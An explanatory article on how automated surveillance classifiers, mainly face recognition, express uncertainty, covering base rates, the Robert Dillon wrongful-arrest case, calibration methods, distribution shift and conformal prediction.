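# How automated surveillance classifiers should convey uncertainty to the analysts who act on them

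## What a surveillance classifier's score does and does not say

Automated surveillance classifiers are computer programs that assign a category or score to inputs such as face images or messages, which come from cameras, microphones and intercepted communications. Police forces, intelligence agencies and security teams use classifiers because they collect far more material than their staff can look at. In most deployments, an analyst reviews the classifier's output and decides whether to stop someone in the street, open an investigation, forward a name to another force, or do nothing.

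A surveillance classifier's output is always uncertain, but analysts rarely see the uncertainty directly. They see a number, a coloured frame around a face or a phrase such as "possible match". Whether they treat it as a hint or a finding depends partly on how the system's designers, and the colleagues who forward its results, present it. Research on how to present these results draws on statistics, psychology and machine learning, and all of it depends on what the number on the screen measures.

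### From the camera to the decision

Face recognition has the fullest public record of these technologies, from test results to court filings. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs public benchmarks of the technology, described the steps in a conference talk, *Face Recognition* (2026). Software finds the face in a picture and aligns it. A neural network turns the face into a template, a list of numbers designed to come out nearly the same for different photographs of one person. A comparison program then computes a similarity score, which measures how alike two templates are. If the score is above a threshold, the system raises an alert or lists a candidate. The system's owner sets the threshold as a matter of policy, since the mathematics doesn't determine it. A lower threshold finds more of the people the owner is looking for but also flags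 more people who are not being sought.

Analysts receive different output depending on how the system is used. In a live watchlist system, cameras scan passers-by and compare each face with photographs of wanted people, and officers nearby receive an alert when a score crosses the threshold. A retrospective search compares a still picture of an unknown person (the probe image) with a database, such as a police force's custody photographs, and returns a ranked list of possible matches (the candidate list). In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office*, the UK's National Physical Laboratory (2025) assumed that these searches return up to 200 candidates and that more than one officer typically judges them. For searches that an officer makes in the street with a phone photograph, it assumed six candidates.

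Besides face matching, surveillance classifiers include object and event detectors, which read number plates or flag an unattended bag or a person climbing a fence. Message triage software scores intercepted or reported messages so that analysts can read the highest-scoring ones first. All of these systems follow much the same sequence. The software scores an input, then applies a threshold or ranks the scores, and an analyst acts on the result.

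People shape the result before the analyst gives a verdict. A 2019 expert affidavit published by NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, describes the choices in a police face search. Someone picks the probe photo, the database and the algorithm, and may edit the photo. Someone then interprets the list, and someone should confirm the identification through further investigation. Different choices at any of these points can produce a different list of names. An officer who receives only the final name doesn't know what choices were made.

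### How often an alert is right

Two rates describe how a classifier performs in a test, where the testers already know the right answers. The true positive rate is the share of real targets that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. An analyst looking at an alert does not know whether the person is a target, and so needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. This value depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of all screened cases that are real targets. Laboratory tests of the software cannot supply the base rate.

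Suppose 100,000 faces pass a camera and 10 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The system catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 100 | 109 |
| No alert | 1 | 99,890 | 99,891 |
| All | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Nine of 109 alerts are right, or about 8%. Officers who stopped everyone the system flagged would stop eleven people wrongly for each person they were looking for. In general, writing *b* for the base rate,

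positive predictive value = (true positive rate × *b*) / (true positive rate × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

The share of correct alerts is low because the targets are rare. If 1,000 of the 100,000 were on the watchlist, the same software at the same threshold would give 900 true alerts and 99 false ones, so 90% of alerts would be right. The share falls further when screening is broader. An agency that scored ten million messages, ten of them real threats, at the same two rates would get nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones.

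A false positive rate of 0.1% is now pessimistic for live face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police reported false alerts for 0.0003% of more than three million faces, according to the BBC article *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. At that rate, the 100,000 passers-by in the example above would produce 0.3 false alerts on average alongside the nine true ones, and about 97% of alerts would be right. But the 0.0003% is the share of scanned faces that led to false alerts, not the share of alerts that were false, and a rate that low is compatible with almost any positive predictive value.

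Two London pilots illustrate the difference. At railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*. In Croydon, south London, fixed cameras scanned 470,000 people and also gave one false alert, as Biometric Update reported in *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Croydon cameras led to 170 arrests, according to police figures in the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six-month facial recognition trial in London*. If each of those arrests followed a correct alert, more than 99% of Croydon's alerts were right, compared with none at the stations, although the false alert rates were nearly the same. The police had chosen Croydon for its high crime rates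 and its earlier deployments. One error in each place is too few to measure either false alert rate precisely.

A clean record also proves less when it rests on few alerts. Sussex Police reported 61 alerts from 180,000 faces, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. A system that got one alert in 20 wrong would still get 61 in a row right about 4% of the time. Street deployments also reveal little about misses. Nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past the station cameras, so the absence of correct alerts there could mean that none did or that the system missed them.

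### Similarity, accuracy and the chance that a match is right

Analysts, reporters and courts see three quantities that can each be given as a percentage: the similarity score for a pair of images, the overall accuracy of the system, and the probability that a particular match is correct. Only the last measures how likely the software is to have found the right person, and face recognition systems do not normally display it.

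A similarity score has no fixed scale. Grother gave the example of a pair of photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.4118. Both results were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the pair at 0.562, higher than Paravision's score, but that result was a failed match. The results differed in the false match rate at each score, which is how often comparisons between different people score at least that high. The rate was below one in two million for the two recent algorithms and one in 500 for the NEC algorithm.

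Some systems convert the score to a percentage for display. The affidavit that NACDL published mentions a screen that reads "Match 96.03%", as well as scores shown as whole numbers with no stated maximum or as star ratings. The percent sign adds no information, and the expert explained that a 99% score does not mean a 99% chance that the defendant is the person in the picture.

The false match rate is a real frequency, but even it is not the probability of error in a given case. At a rate of one in a million, comparing photographs of two different people will rarely produce a false match, but searching a database of 12 million other people, the size Grother used for a demonstration, will produce about a dozen.

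Overall accuracy describes how a system performs on a particular set of test images. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were among roughly 180,000 reference images, and the algorithm ranked the right person first every time. With a threshold of 3,500 on that algorithm's scale, it also returned nobody when the person was absent from the reference images. These excellent results make it hard to maintain that face recognition is unreliable in general, but they come from 401 cooperative subjects, photographed in focus with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The laboratory cautions that scores shift with image quality, so a force may have to adjust the threshold for its own pictures. According to Grother, search succeeds if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the photograph there is not too old, nobody has manipulated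 the image, and its quality problems are limited.

An average can also hide differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory raised the system's threshold until it found only 95% of subjects overall. At that setting, the system found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women. There was no such gap at the thresholds that gave perfect results.

Rare targets also make overall accuracy misleading, if accuracy means the share of all decisions that are correct. In the example of the 100,000 passers-by, the system makes 99,899 correct decisions, so it is 99.9% accurate, but 92% of its alerts are wrong. A system that never raised an alert would be more accurate, at 99.99%.

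### When the person sought is not in the database

A search without a threshold always produces a best match, because the software only ranks candidates. Grother illustrated this with a list of eight candidates whose scores ran from 3.142 down to 0.016. If the top face is the right person and somebody deletes that record, the face with 2.998 moves up to first place and the list looks much as it did before. With a threshold of 3.0, the same search would return no candidates, which is the correct result when the person is absent. Investigators often search with no threshold, or a low one, because they would rather look through wrong faces than miss the right one. This is reasonable as long as everyone who later handles the result knows that the search would have produced a list even if the person were absent.

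The wrong faces on such a list are the closest lookalikes among thousands or millions of people, and a larger database tends to contain closer ones. An analyst who checks the top candidate by eye will therefore find a resemblance whether or not it is the right person. The analyst also can't identify the right person by rank alone. According to police documents that the expert in the NACDL affidavit had seen, one department investigated and charged a person whom the algorithm had ranked 319th by similarity.

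Poor pictures often produce low scores, so the threshold catches them, but Grother showed that they can also produce high scores. In one comparison, a face image of 32 by 24 pixels scored high against a larger image of someone else. With pictures taken from the side, the software misses more true matches and also accepts more false ones.

A score can differ widely from the probability that a candidate is the right person, as these invented figures show. Suppose the person in the probe image is in the database in half of all searches, and that person's own photograph scores 93% or more in eight out of ten of those cases. A hundred searches then yield 40 correct candidates with scores that high. If the images are sharp, perhaps one stranger reaches 93% across all hundred searches, so 40 of the 41 high-scoring candidates, or 98%, are the right person. If the images are blurred and the database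 is very large, four strangers might reach 93% in every search, so only 40 of the 440 high-scoring candidates, or 9%, are the right person. The analyst sees "93%" in both situations. To tell them apart, someone has to calibrate the system by checking its scores against known outcomes on similar images.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

A case in Florida shows what can follow when people receive a score without this context. The fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, filed for Robert Dillon in July 2026 against the city of Jacksonville Beach, the Jacksonville sheriff and two officers. It is one side's account, written to win a lawsuit. The lawyers write "upon information and belief" where they lack direct proof, including in several statements about the face search.

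Late on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day an officer took two phone photographs, which the lawyers believe were of a computer screen playing the surveillance footage. The man's face was low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, a CBS News report, describes a training presentation for the state's face search system that warned against such angles and lighting. The restaurant's manager told the investigating officer that the man was a regular customer. The officer sent the pictures to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search.

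On December 15 the sergeant emailed the result. The investigating officer's notes record it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. The ACLU alleges, on information and belief, that the sergeant did not say how many candidates the search had returned, what they had scored, how poor the picture was, or that the result was only a lead. The July complaint does not establish which system ran the search. CBS News, reporting on the original June complaint, named it as FACESNXT, which the Pinellas County sheriff operates for agencies across Florida. Without the algorithm's name and version, nobody can look up how often it gives photos of two different people a score of 93% or higher.

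Contrary evidence turned up quickly. The investigating officer phoned Dillon the same day, and Dillon denied any involvement, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024 a crime analyst checked licence plate reader records for Dillon's two vehicles over three days around the incident and found no record of either in the county. The plate search was fairly weak evidence, since a driver may not pass a reader or may use another car. The manager's remark was stronger evidence, because a man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular.

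However, the manager picked Dillon from a lineup of six photographs and wrote that she was "100% percent sure", although she had been too busy that night to see or hear all of the man's dealings with the girl. The ACLU argues that her choice merely repeated the software's error, because the search had selected Dillon for resembling the man in the footage, while the police chose the other five faces for resembling Dillon. In a lineup built that way, an innocent lookalike will usually be the closest to what the witness remembers. The lineup was perhaps not worthless, since a witness who knew a regular customer well might still have rejected a lookalike. But it could not count as a second, independent identification, because both results rested on the same resemblance.

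The officer requested a warrant on July 31, 2024, repeating the 93% figure and describing Dillon as the person both the manager and the face search had identified. According to the ACLU, the application omitted the plate search, the phone call, the manager's description of a regular customer, the distance to Fort Myers and the quality of the picture. A judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26, and Dillon spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped all charges on October 24.

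Two of the defendants, the Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, told Hipos and Yu (2026), in *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest*, that they could not comment. The Jacksonville Beach police had said earlier, in a statement the ACLU quotes, that the decision to issue a warrant lay solely with the State Attorney's Office. The Pinellas sheriff was a defendant in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) but is no longer one in the July version. The sheriff's office denied that it had failed to train officers and said that "facial recognition results are never 'matches'". It blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer for treating the search result as sufficient grounds for an arrest and called the affair "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition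 pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. That is fair to the software, which ranked faces as its makers intended, but it does not explain how the word "match" entered the case. According to the investigating officer's notes, the word came from the sergeant who reported the search, so the officer received a conclusion rather than a candidate list.

The ACLU recounts two other cases involving the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. In 2015 its staff searched with a poor photograph and the algorithm returned a low score, but an analyst still sent detectives the picture and criminal record of one man, Willie Allen Lynch, as the likely offender. The detectives later conceded that they had not received the other candidates' photographs. In March 2026 police arrested Jalil Richardson for an auto theft in Jacksonville after what the office called an "85% match" and a photo lineup. Richardson had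 been at work 400 miles away, the lawyers say, and spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges.

The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. Dillon is one of the 15, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition match*. The total may already be out of date, because the complaint does not name Alain Vizcay Osorio. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge in Kentucky allowed his suit over a 2024 arrest to go ahead. Cases become public mostly when someone sues or a journalist reports on them, so 15 is a minimum. Calculating an error rate would also require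 knowing how many searches the police ran and how many of them ended in an arrest.

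## Calibrating scores, and why calibration fails in new conditions

A police force that wants the number on an analyst's screen to be the probability that a match is correct needs to add a calibrator, a much smaller program that converts the classifier's scores into probabilities. To build it, engineers run the classifier on held-out labelled data, meaning cases that developers did not use to train the classifier and whose correct labels are known. They then measure how often each score corresponded to a real target and fit a curve to the results.

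Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(prediction is correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1.

Of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. "On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) reported that the networks it tested were right much less often than their confidence implied. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. That extra confidence remains when the network classifies new cases and gets some wrong.

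### Turning a score into a probability

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. For a score *s*, the calibrated probability is

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*)).

Engineers choose *a*, which sets the curve's steepness, and *b*, which moves it sideways, to make the observed outcomes as probable as possible. If the best fit is *a* = 12 and *b* = −6, a similarity score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 50%, and a score of 0.7 becomes 92%.

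Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability, so the curve need not be S-shaped. It finds the non-decreasing function *f* that minimises Σ(*f*(*sᵢ*) − *yᵢ*)², where *yᵢ* is 1 for a target and 0 for a non-target. The result is a step function. If 3 of 10 cases with scores near 0.60 are targets, but only 2 of 10 with scores near 0.65, the method pools the two groups and gives both a probability of 25%. The steps can follow any rising pattern, but each step's probability is estimated only from the cases in that step, so isotonic regression usually needs more data than Platt scaling.

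Temperature scaling suits classifiers that choose among several categories. Before a neural network gives probabilities, it computes a raw number *z* for each category. Temperature scaling divides all of these by one constant, *T*:

*qₖ* = e^(*zₖ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*).

Suppose an object detector computes 4 for "bag", 1 for "box" and 0 for "dog". With *T* = 1 it assigns "bag" a probability of 94%, and with *T* = 2 it assigns 74%. Changing *T* doesn't change the order of the categories, so it affects the detector's confidence but not its accuracy.

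Simple methods did best in the tests by Guo and colleagues. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an average calibration error of 16.53%. Temperature scaling cut this to 1.26% and isotonic regression to 4.99%. Matrix scaling, with its roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers, fitted noise in the calibration data and raised the error to 25.49%. All these methods assume that the training data, the calibration data and the new cases come from the same distribution, but this is often untrue in surveillance.

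### Measuring calibration

To draw a reliability diagram, testers sort fresh labelled cases into bins by stated probability and plot the share of real targets in each bin against the average probability stated there. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and points below it mean that the stated probabilities are too high. An invented test of 1,000 cases might give these results:

| Stated probability | Cases | Real targets | Observed share | Gap |
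|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 80 | 10% | 0 points |
| 50% | 150 | 60 | 40% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into an average gap, weighted by the number of cases *nₘ* in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (*nₘ*/*n*) × |observed shareₘ − stated probabilityₘ|.

The ECE here is only 2.5 percentage points, but analysts will mostly act on the cases in the bottom row, where the gap is 20 points. Nearly every case in surveillance gets a probability close to zero, so a system can have a tiny ECE even if the probabilities attached to its alerts are much too high. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. This measure is noisy when the bin is small. With 50 cases, an observed share of 70% is compatible with a true share of 60% or 80%.

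ECE also rewards useless answers. In the invented test 17.5% of the cases are targets, and a system that answered "17.5%" every time would have an ECE of zero. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, guards against this:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ(*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

A lower Brier score is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) breaks the score down into uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. Resolution measures how well the system separates likely targets from unlikely ones, and reliability measures miscalibration. In the invented test, the score is 0.144 − 0.026 + 0.004 = 0.122. The system that always answers "17.5%" gets 0.144 because it has no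 resolution.

Rare targets make the Brier score misleading, just as they do overall accuracy. In the earlier watchlist example, a system that gave everyone a probability of zero would score 0.0001, which is almost perfect. Testers therefore need separate results for high-scoring cases. They should also distrust small differences in ECE. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, relies mainly on the Brier score and a similar logarithmic measure, because ECE can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins.

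### Right on average, wrong for one camera or group

Suppose a calibrator assigns a probability of 80% to 100 matches from an entrance camera and 100 from a car park camera. If 95 of the entrance matches and 65 of the car park matches are correct, then 160 of the 200 are correct overall. The reliability diagram therefore shows perfect calibration, even though 80% is too low for the entrance and too high for the car park. A calibrator that receives only the score cannot fix this, because it must assign the same probability to equal scores.

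The same thing happens with groups of people. *FairCal* (Salvador, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) tested FaceNet, an older face recognition network, on 23,541 pairs of photographs with labels for four ethnic groups. Calibrating the similarity score alone left an average calibration error of 6.37% within the groups, on a measure that does not use bins. The paper's own method sorts faces into 100 clusters according to their templates and fits a separate curve to each cluster. It needs no ethnic labels, and it cut the error to 1.37%. With ArcFace, a stronger network, on a second set of photographs, the error fell only from 2.57% to 2.49%.

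Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, show that with FaceNet, a single calibration curve overstated the probability that a match between Asian faces was right and understated it for white faces. They argue that fitting one curve per ethnic group would not be enough because scores vary too much within each group. Their calibrator uses both the similarity score and the average of the two face templates, so the same score can give different probabilities for different kinds of face.

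Finer calibration needs more data from every group. Brown and Russell removed 95% of the African pairs from the calibration data and tested on the same African faces. The Brier score of Platt scaling barely changed, from 0.0745 to 0.0753. Their linear calibrator had a better score than Platt scaling before the removal, at 0.0659, but a worse one afterward, at 0.0771, although it still ranked the pairs better. An agency with few labelled pictures from a given group or camera could therefore make its probabilities worse by calibrating more finely.

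### Night footage and new cameras

A calibrator fitted to daytime footage applies the same curve after dark, even though blur and noise have changed what a given score means. According to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, a leading algorithm misses about one true match in 500 when it compares two mugshots, but about one in 30 when it compares a picture from a kiosk camera with visa photographs. Kiosk pictures are still easier to match than most surveillance footage.

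Statisticians speak of covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label, given the input, does not. They correct for it by giving each old case *x* a weight equal to its frequency in the new conditions divided by its frequency in the old ones:

*w*(*x*) = *p*_new(*x*) / *p*_old(*x*).

Suppose a force has 10,000 labelled pictures, 50 of them taken at night, and installs a camera that takes half its pictures at night. To match that mix, each night picture gets a weight of 100 and each day picture a weight of about 0.5. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², the 10,000 weighted pictures are only as informative as about 200 equally weighted ones, and half of the result depends on the 50 night pictures. If the old data contain no night pictures, weighting cannot help.

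Weighting the old cases by score alone misses differences in image quality, because the score does not show whether the pictures were sharp or blurred. Given everything visible in two pictures, the probability that they show the same person may not depend on the camera. But a calibrator usually receives only the score, so it needs brightness, face size or some other measure of image quality as an extra input.

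### Fewer targets than before

A change in the base rate can be corrected exactly if nothing else has changed. Suppose a police force calibrates a system on pictures referred by officers, 10% of which show a wanted person. It then connects the system to a street camera, where 0.1% of passers-by are wanted. The calibrator, still fitted to the referred pictures, converts one face's score to a probability of 0.90.

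The correction works with odds, which are the probability of being a target divided by the probability of not being one. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the score = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio says how many times more often targets get this score than non-targets do. In the referred pictures, the odds before seeing the score were 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 afterwards. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9 ÷ (1/9) = 81. In the street the odds beforehand are 1 to 999, so the odds afterwards are 81/999, or about 0.081. That is a probability of 0.081/1.081, or about 7.5%. In general, for a calibrated probability *p*, an old base rate *b* and a new base rate *b′*,

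*p′* = *p*(*b′*/*b*) / [*p*(*b′*/*b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b′*)/(1 − *b*)].

The evidence in the picture is as strong as before, but an analyst who trusts a "90%" score from the street camera will be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

The calculation assumes that only the proportion of targets has changed, and that the scores within each group, targets and non-targets, are distributed as before. That is doubtful in this example. Officers probably referred many of the innocent people because they resembled someone on the list, whereas passers-by were not selected this way. High scores would then be rarer among non-targets in the street than among those in the referred pictures, and the true probability would be above 7.5%. Poorer pictures or a longer watchlist could lower it.

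Probabilities from published face calibration studies need the same correction. Half of the pairs in Salvador and colleagues' first set of photographs, and a quarter of those in the second, show the same person. A calibrator fitted to equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs might give a pair a 99% probability of being a match. If one in 1,000 of the pairs that a force compares is a true match, the corrected probability is about 9%.

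A force can rarely be sure of the new base rate, and an error in it changes the probability almost in proportion. If the share of wanted people in the street is 0.2% rather than 0.1%, the probability is 14% rather than 7.5%. Counting alerts is not a reliable way to estimate the base rate when targets are this rare, because a small error in the false positive rate can ruin the estimate. In the earlier watchlist example, 109 alerts imply 10 targets if the false positive rate is 0.1%, but a negative number of targets if it is assumed to be 0.11%. The force therefore needs independent information about who is passing, or it should give the probability as a range.

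### New definitions and people who adapt

Sometimes the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. If a government bans an organisation, messages praising it may change overnight from lawful opinion to something a triage system should flag. A transport operator may decide that a bag counts as unattended after two minutes instead of ten. The old scores still reflect the old definition. Reweighting the old data or adjusting the base rate will not repair the calibration, but the agency can keep its old messages and have people relabel them under the new definition.

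When a correction for changed inputs fails, the cause may be poorly estimated weights rather than a change in what the labels mean. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* therefore tests each assumption separately and does not treat a failed correction as proof of such a change.

People also change their behaviour to avoid detection, for example by pulling up hoods, covering number plates or replacing words that they think will attract attention. Suppose half the wanted people in the street example wear something that keeps their scores well below the level that the calibrator converts to 0.90. Targets now get that score half as often, so the likelihood ratio falls from 81 to about 40, and the probability in the street falls from 7.5% to 3.9%. Low scores also become less reassuring, because some of them belong to disguised targets. The base-rate correction fails here because targets no longer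 look the same. Recalibration helps only until people change their behaviour again.

### What the measurements show

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran an early large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. They applied 80 distortions, such as blur, to the test images in two standard collections. They fitted temperature scaling to undistorted images. They also tried ensembles, averaging the probabilities from ten separately trained networks. The table gives the median ECE across the distortions and the upper quartile, which the worst quarter of distortions exceeded.

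| Images | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |

Every method's calibration worsened as the images became more distorted. Temperature scaling still helped with these images, but on altered ad-click data it raised the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.7% to 11.3%.

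Some newer image classifiers can become better calibrated in new conditions. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six models on ImageNet and 97 altered versions of it. The three newest models were underconfident on ordinary images, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. Distribution shift usually pushes models toward overconfidence, which partly cancelled this underconfidence. On a freshly collected version of ImageNet, the newer models' ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older models' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

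Recalibration can remove this useful margin. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, from 9.4% to 1.6% on ordinary images. But under the strongest distortion, it left the ECE of EVA, another newer model, 3.4 points higher than without recalibration. A team that expects harsh conditions should therefore check whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident before recalibrating it. The team should use its own footage for this check, because Hekler and colleagues found that patterns from ImageNet did not reliably hold for medical images.

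Blur added by software only approximates a real change of equipment or place. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, including new medical scanners, other patient populations and wildlife cameras in new locations. Classifiers that started from large pretrained models were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both before and after the shift. Ensembles also helped, and combining the two gave the best results. Methods designed for shifted data did not always beat simpler ones, and improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

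Calibration fitted to clear satellite images can fail badly on cloudy ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), temperature scaling fitted to clear images barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) under heavy cloud, which went from 40.0% to 40.3%. The cloud hid much of the ground, and the calibrator had no cloudy examples to learn from.

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, did much better on milder shifts. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 3.92% for an unadjusted model on four altered versions of ImageNet, which include sketches and artistic renderings. The study's tuning method cut this to 2.03%. But here too, averages hide differences between kinds of picture. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), an unadjusted model had an ECE of 1.60% on Caltech's photographs of everyday objects and 9.12% on EuroSAT's satellite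 pictures. Neither result shows that such a model is safe to use on dark street footage, which may resemble the satellite pictures more than the sketches.

The same problem arises in message triage when an agency calibrates scores in one language and then applies them to messages in another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated language models on mathematics questions in some languages and tested them in others. The study's method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 8%, compared with 14% for the models' raw probabilities. But the method's formal guarantee no longer applied after the change of language, and a variant that did well on familiar data did worse than the simpler version. Threats and slang will probably be harder, because they lack the clear answers that mathematics questions have.

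### Ensembles and fresh labels

An ensemble helps when its members give different predictions for unfamiliar inputs. If three networks give a blurred object probabilities of 97%, 55% and 20% of being a weapon, the average is 57%, and the wide spread is a warning. Ovadia and colleagues found that an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Roschewitz and colleagues got better results on shifted data by calibrating each network before averaging than by calibrating the average.

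Averaging several networks assumes that they make different mistakes. This is only partly true in surveillance, because networks that all learned from daytime pictures may fail in the same way at night. *Beyond Accuracy* found that ensembles reduced the error under heavy cloud, but it remained large. Averaging also does not correct for a new base rate or a new definition. A police force usually buys its face recognition software and cannot retrain it, so it would have to combine products from several suppliers. It would first need to convert their scores to probabilities, because the raw scales are not comparable.

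The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels from the new conditions. Salvador and colleagues expected a substantially different dataset to need new calibration, and they called calibration for never-seen data an open problem. Brown and Russell caution that a correction learned with one set of cameras or one population may not transfer to another.

Checking calibration takes a lot of labelling when targets are rare. To check a stated probability of 80% to within about eight percentage points, a team needs roughly 100 labelled cases at that level, and to check it to within 2.5 points it needs about 1,000. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample has to contain 100,000 people to include about 100 targets. The team can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring cases and giving each of them less weight when it estimates calibration. It can also add volunteers' photographs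 to a test watchlist and have the volunteers walk past the new camera. This gives the team labels it can be sure of for that camera and its lighting, but volunteers do not hide their faces as a wanted person might.

The new labels must be correct, and they must come from the conditions in which the system will run next. Police records often don't provide correct labels. In Robert Dillon's case, the restaurant manager's choice from the lineup would have looked like confirmation of the face search, although it was not independent of that search. A calibrator trained on such confirmations would estimate how often people agree with the software rather than how often it is right. Unflagged cases usually get no label.

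### Monitoring for drift

A drift monitor compares recent inputs or scores with those from when the team calibrated the system. It might track brightness, the size of faces in pixels, or the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of scores. It needs no labels, so an agency can run it every hour. It should quickly detect changes caused by a dirty lens, a camera knocked out of position or a software update.

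The method assumes that harmful changes noticeably affect most of the data, but in surveillance most of the data comes from non-targets. In the watchlist example, doubling the number of targets from 10 to 20 would raise the expected number of alerts from 109 to 118, but chance alone often moves the count by ten or more. Wanted people who cover their faces would be just as hard to notice among 100,000 others. A new definition changes no inputs. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the probabilities still hold. An alarm does not show what the new probabilities should be, so the sensible response is to collect labels.

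Even simple monitoring would have been an improvement at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to look for shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Federal Trade Commission found that the company did not test or monitor the system's accuracy once it was running, enforce image quality standards or track false alerts. Staff followed, searched and confronted customers because of bad matches.

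### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers designed to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In its standard form, engineers take *n* labelled cases and measure how poorly the true answer fits each one, for example as one minus the probability that the classifier gave it. They sort these numbers from smallest to largest and use the one in position (*n* + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, as a cutoff. With 999 cases, the cutoff is the 900th smallest number. For a new case, the set includes every answer whose number is no higher than the cutoff. The set for a message might contain "threat", "harmless", or both. If it contains both, the analyst can see that the classifier could not rule out either.

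The guarantee holds for any classifier, however badly calibrated, as long as the new case and the labelled cases are exchangeable. This means that their joint probability does not depend on their order, as with random draws from one unchanging source. A new camera or a new wave of slang breaks this condition. *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025) calibrated prediction sets for vision-language models on one collection of questions about images and tested them on others, with a target of 90%. The sets contained the right answer 92.8% of the time on average across collections, but when one particular collection supplied the calibration data, the figure was only 83% on two of the others.

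Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If 0.1% of messages are threats, a system can leave "threat" out of every set and still be right 99.9% of the time. Engineers can prevent this by computing one cutoff from labelled threats and another from labelled harmless messages. The rate then holds within each category, and it still holds if threats become more or less common, as long as threats and harmless messages each look as they did before. Guaranteeing 90% for threats requires at least nine labelled threats, and guaranteeing 99% requires at least 99.

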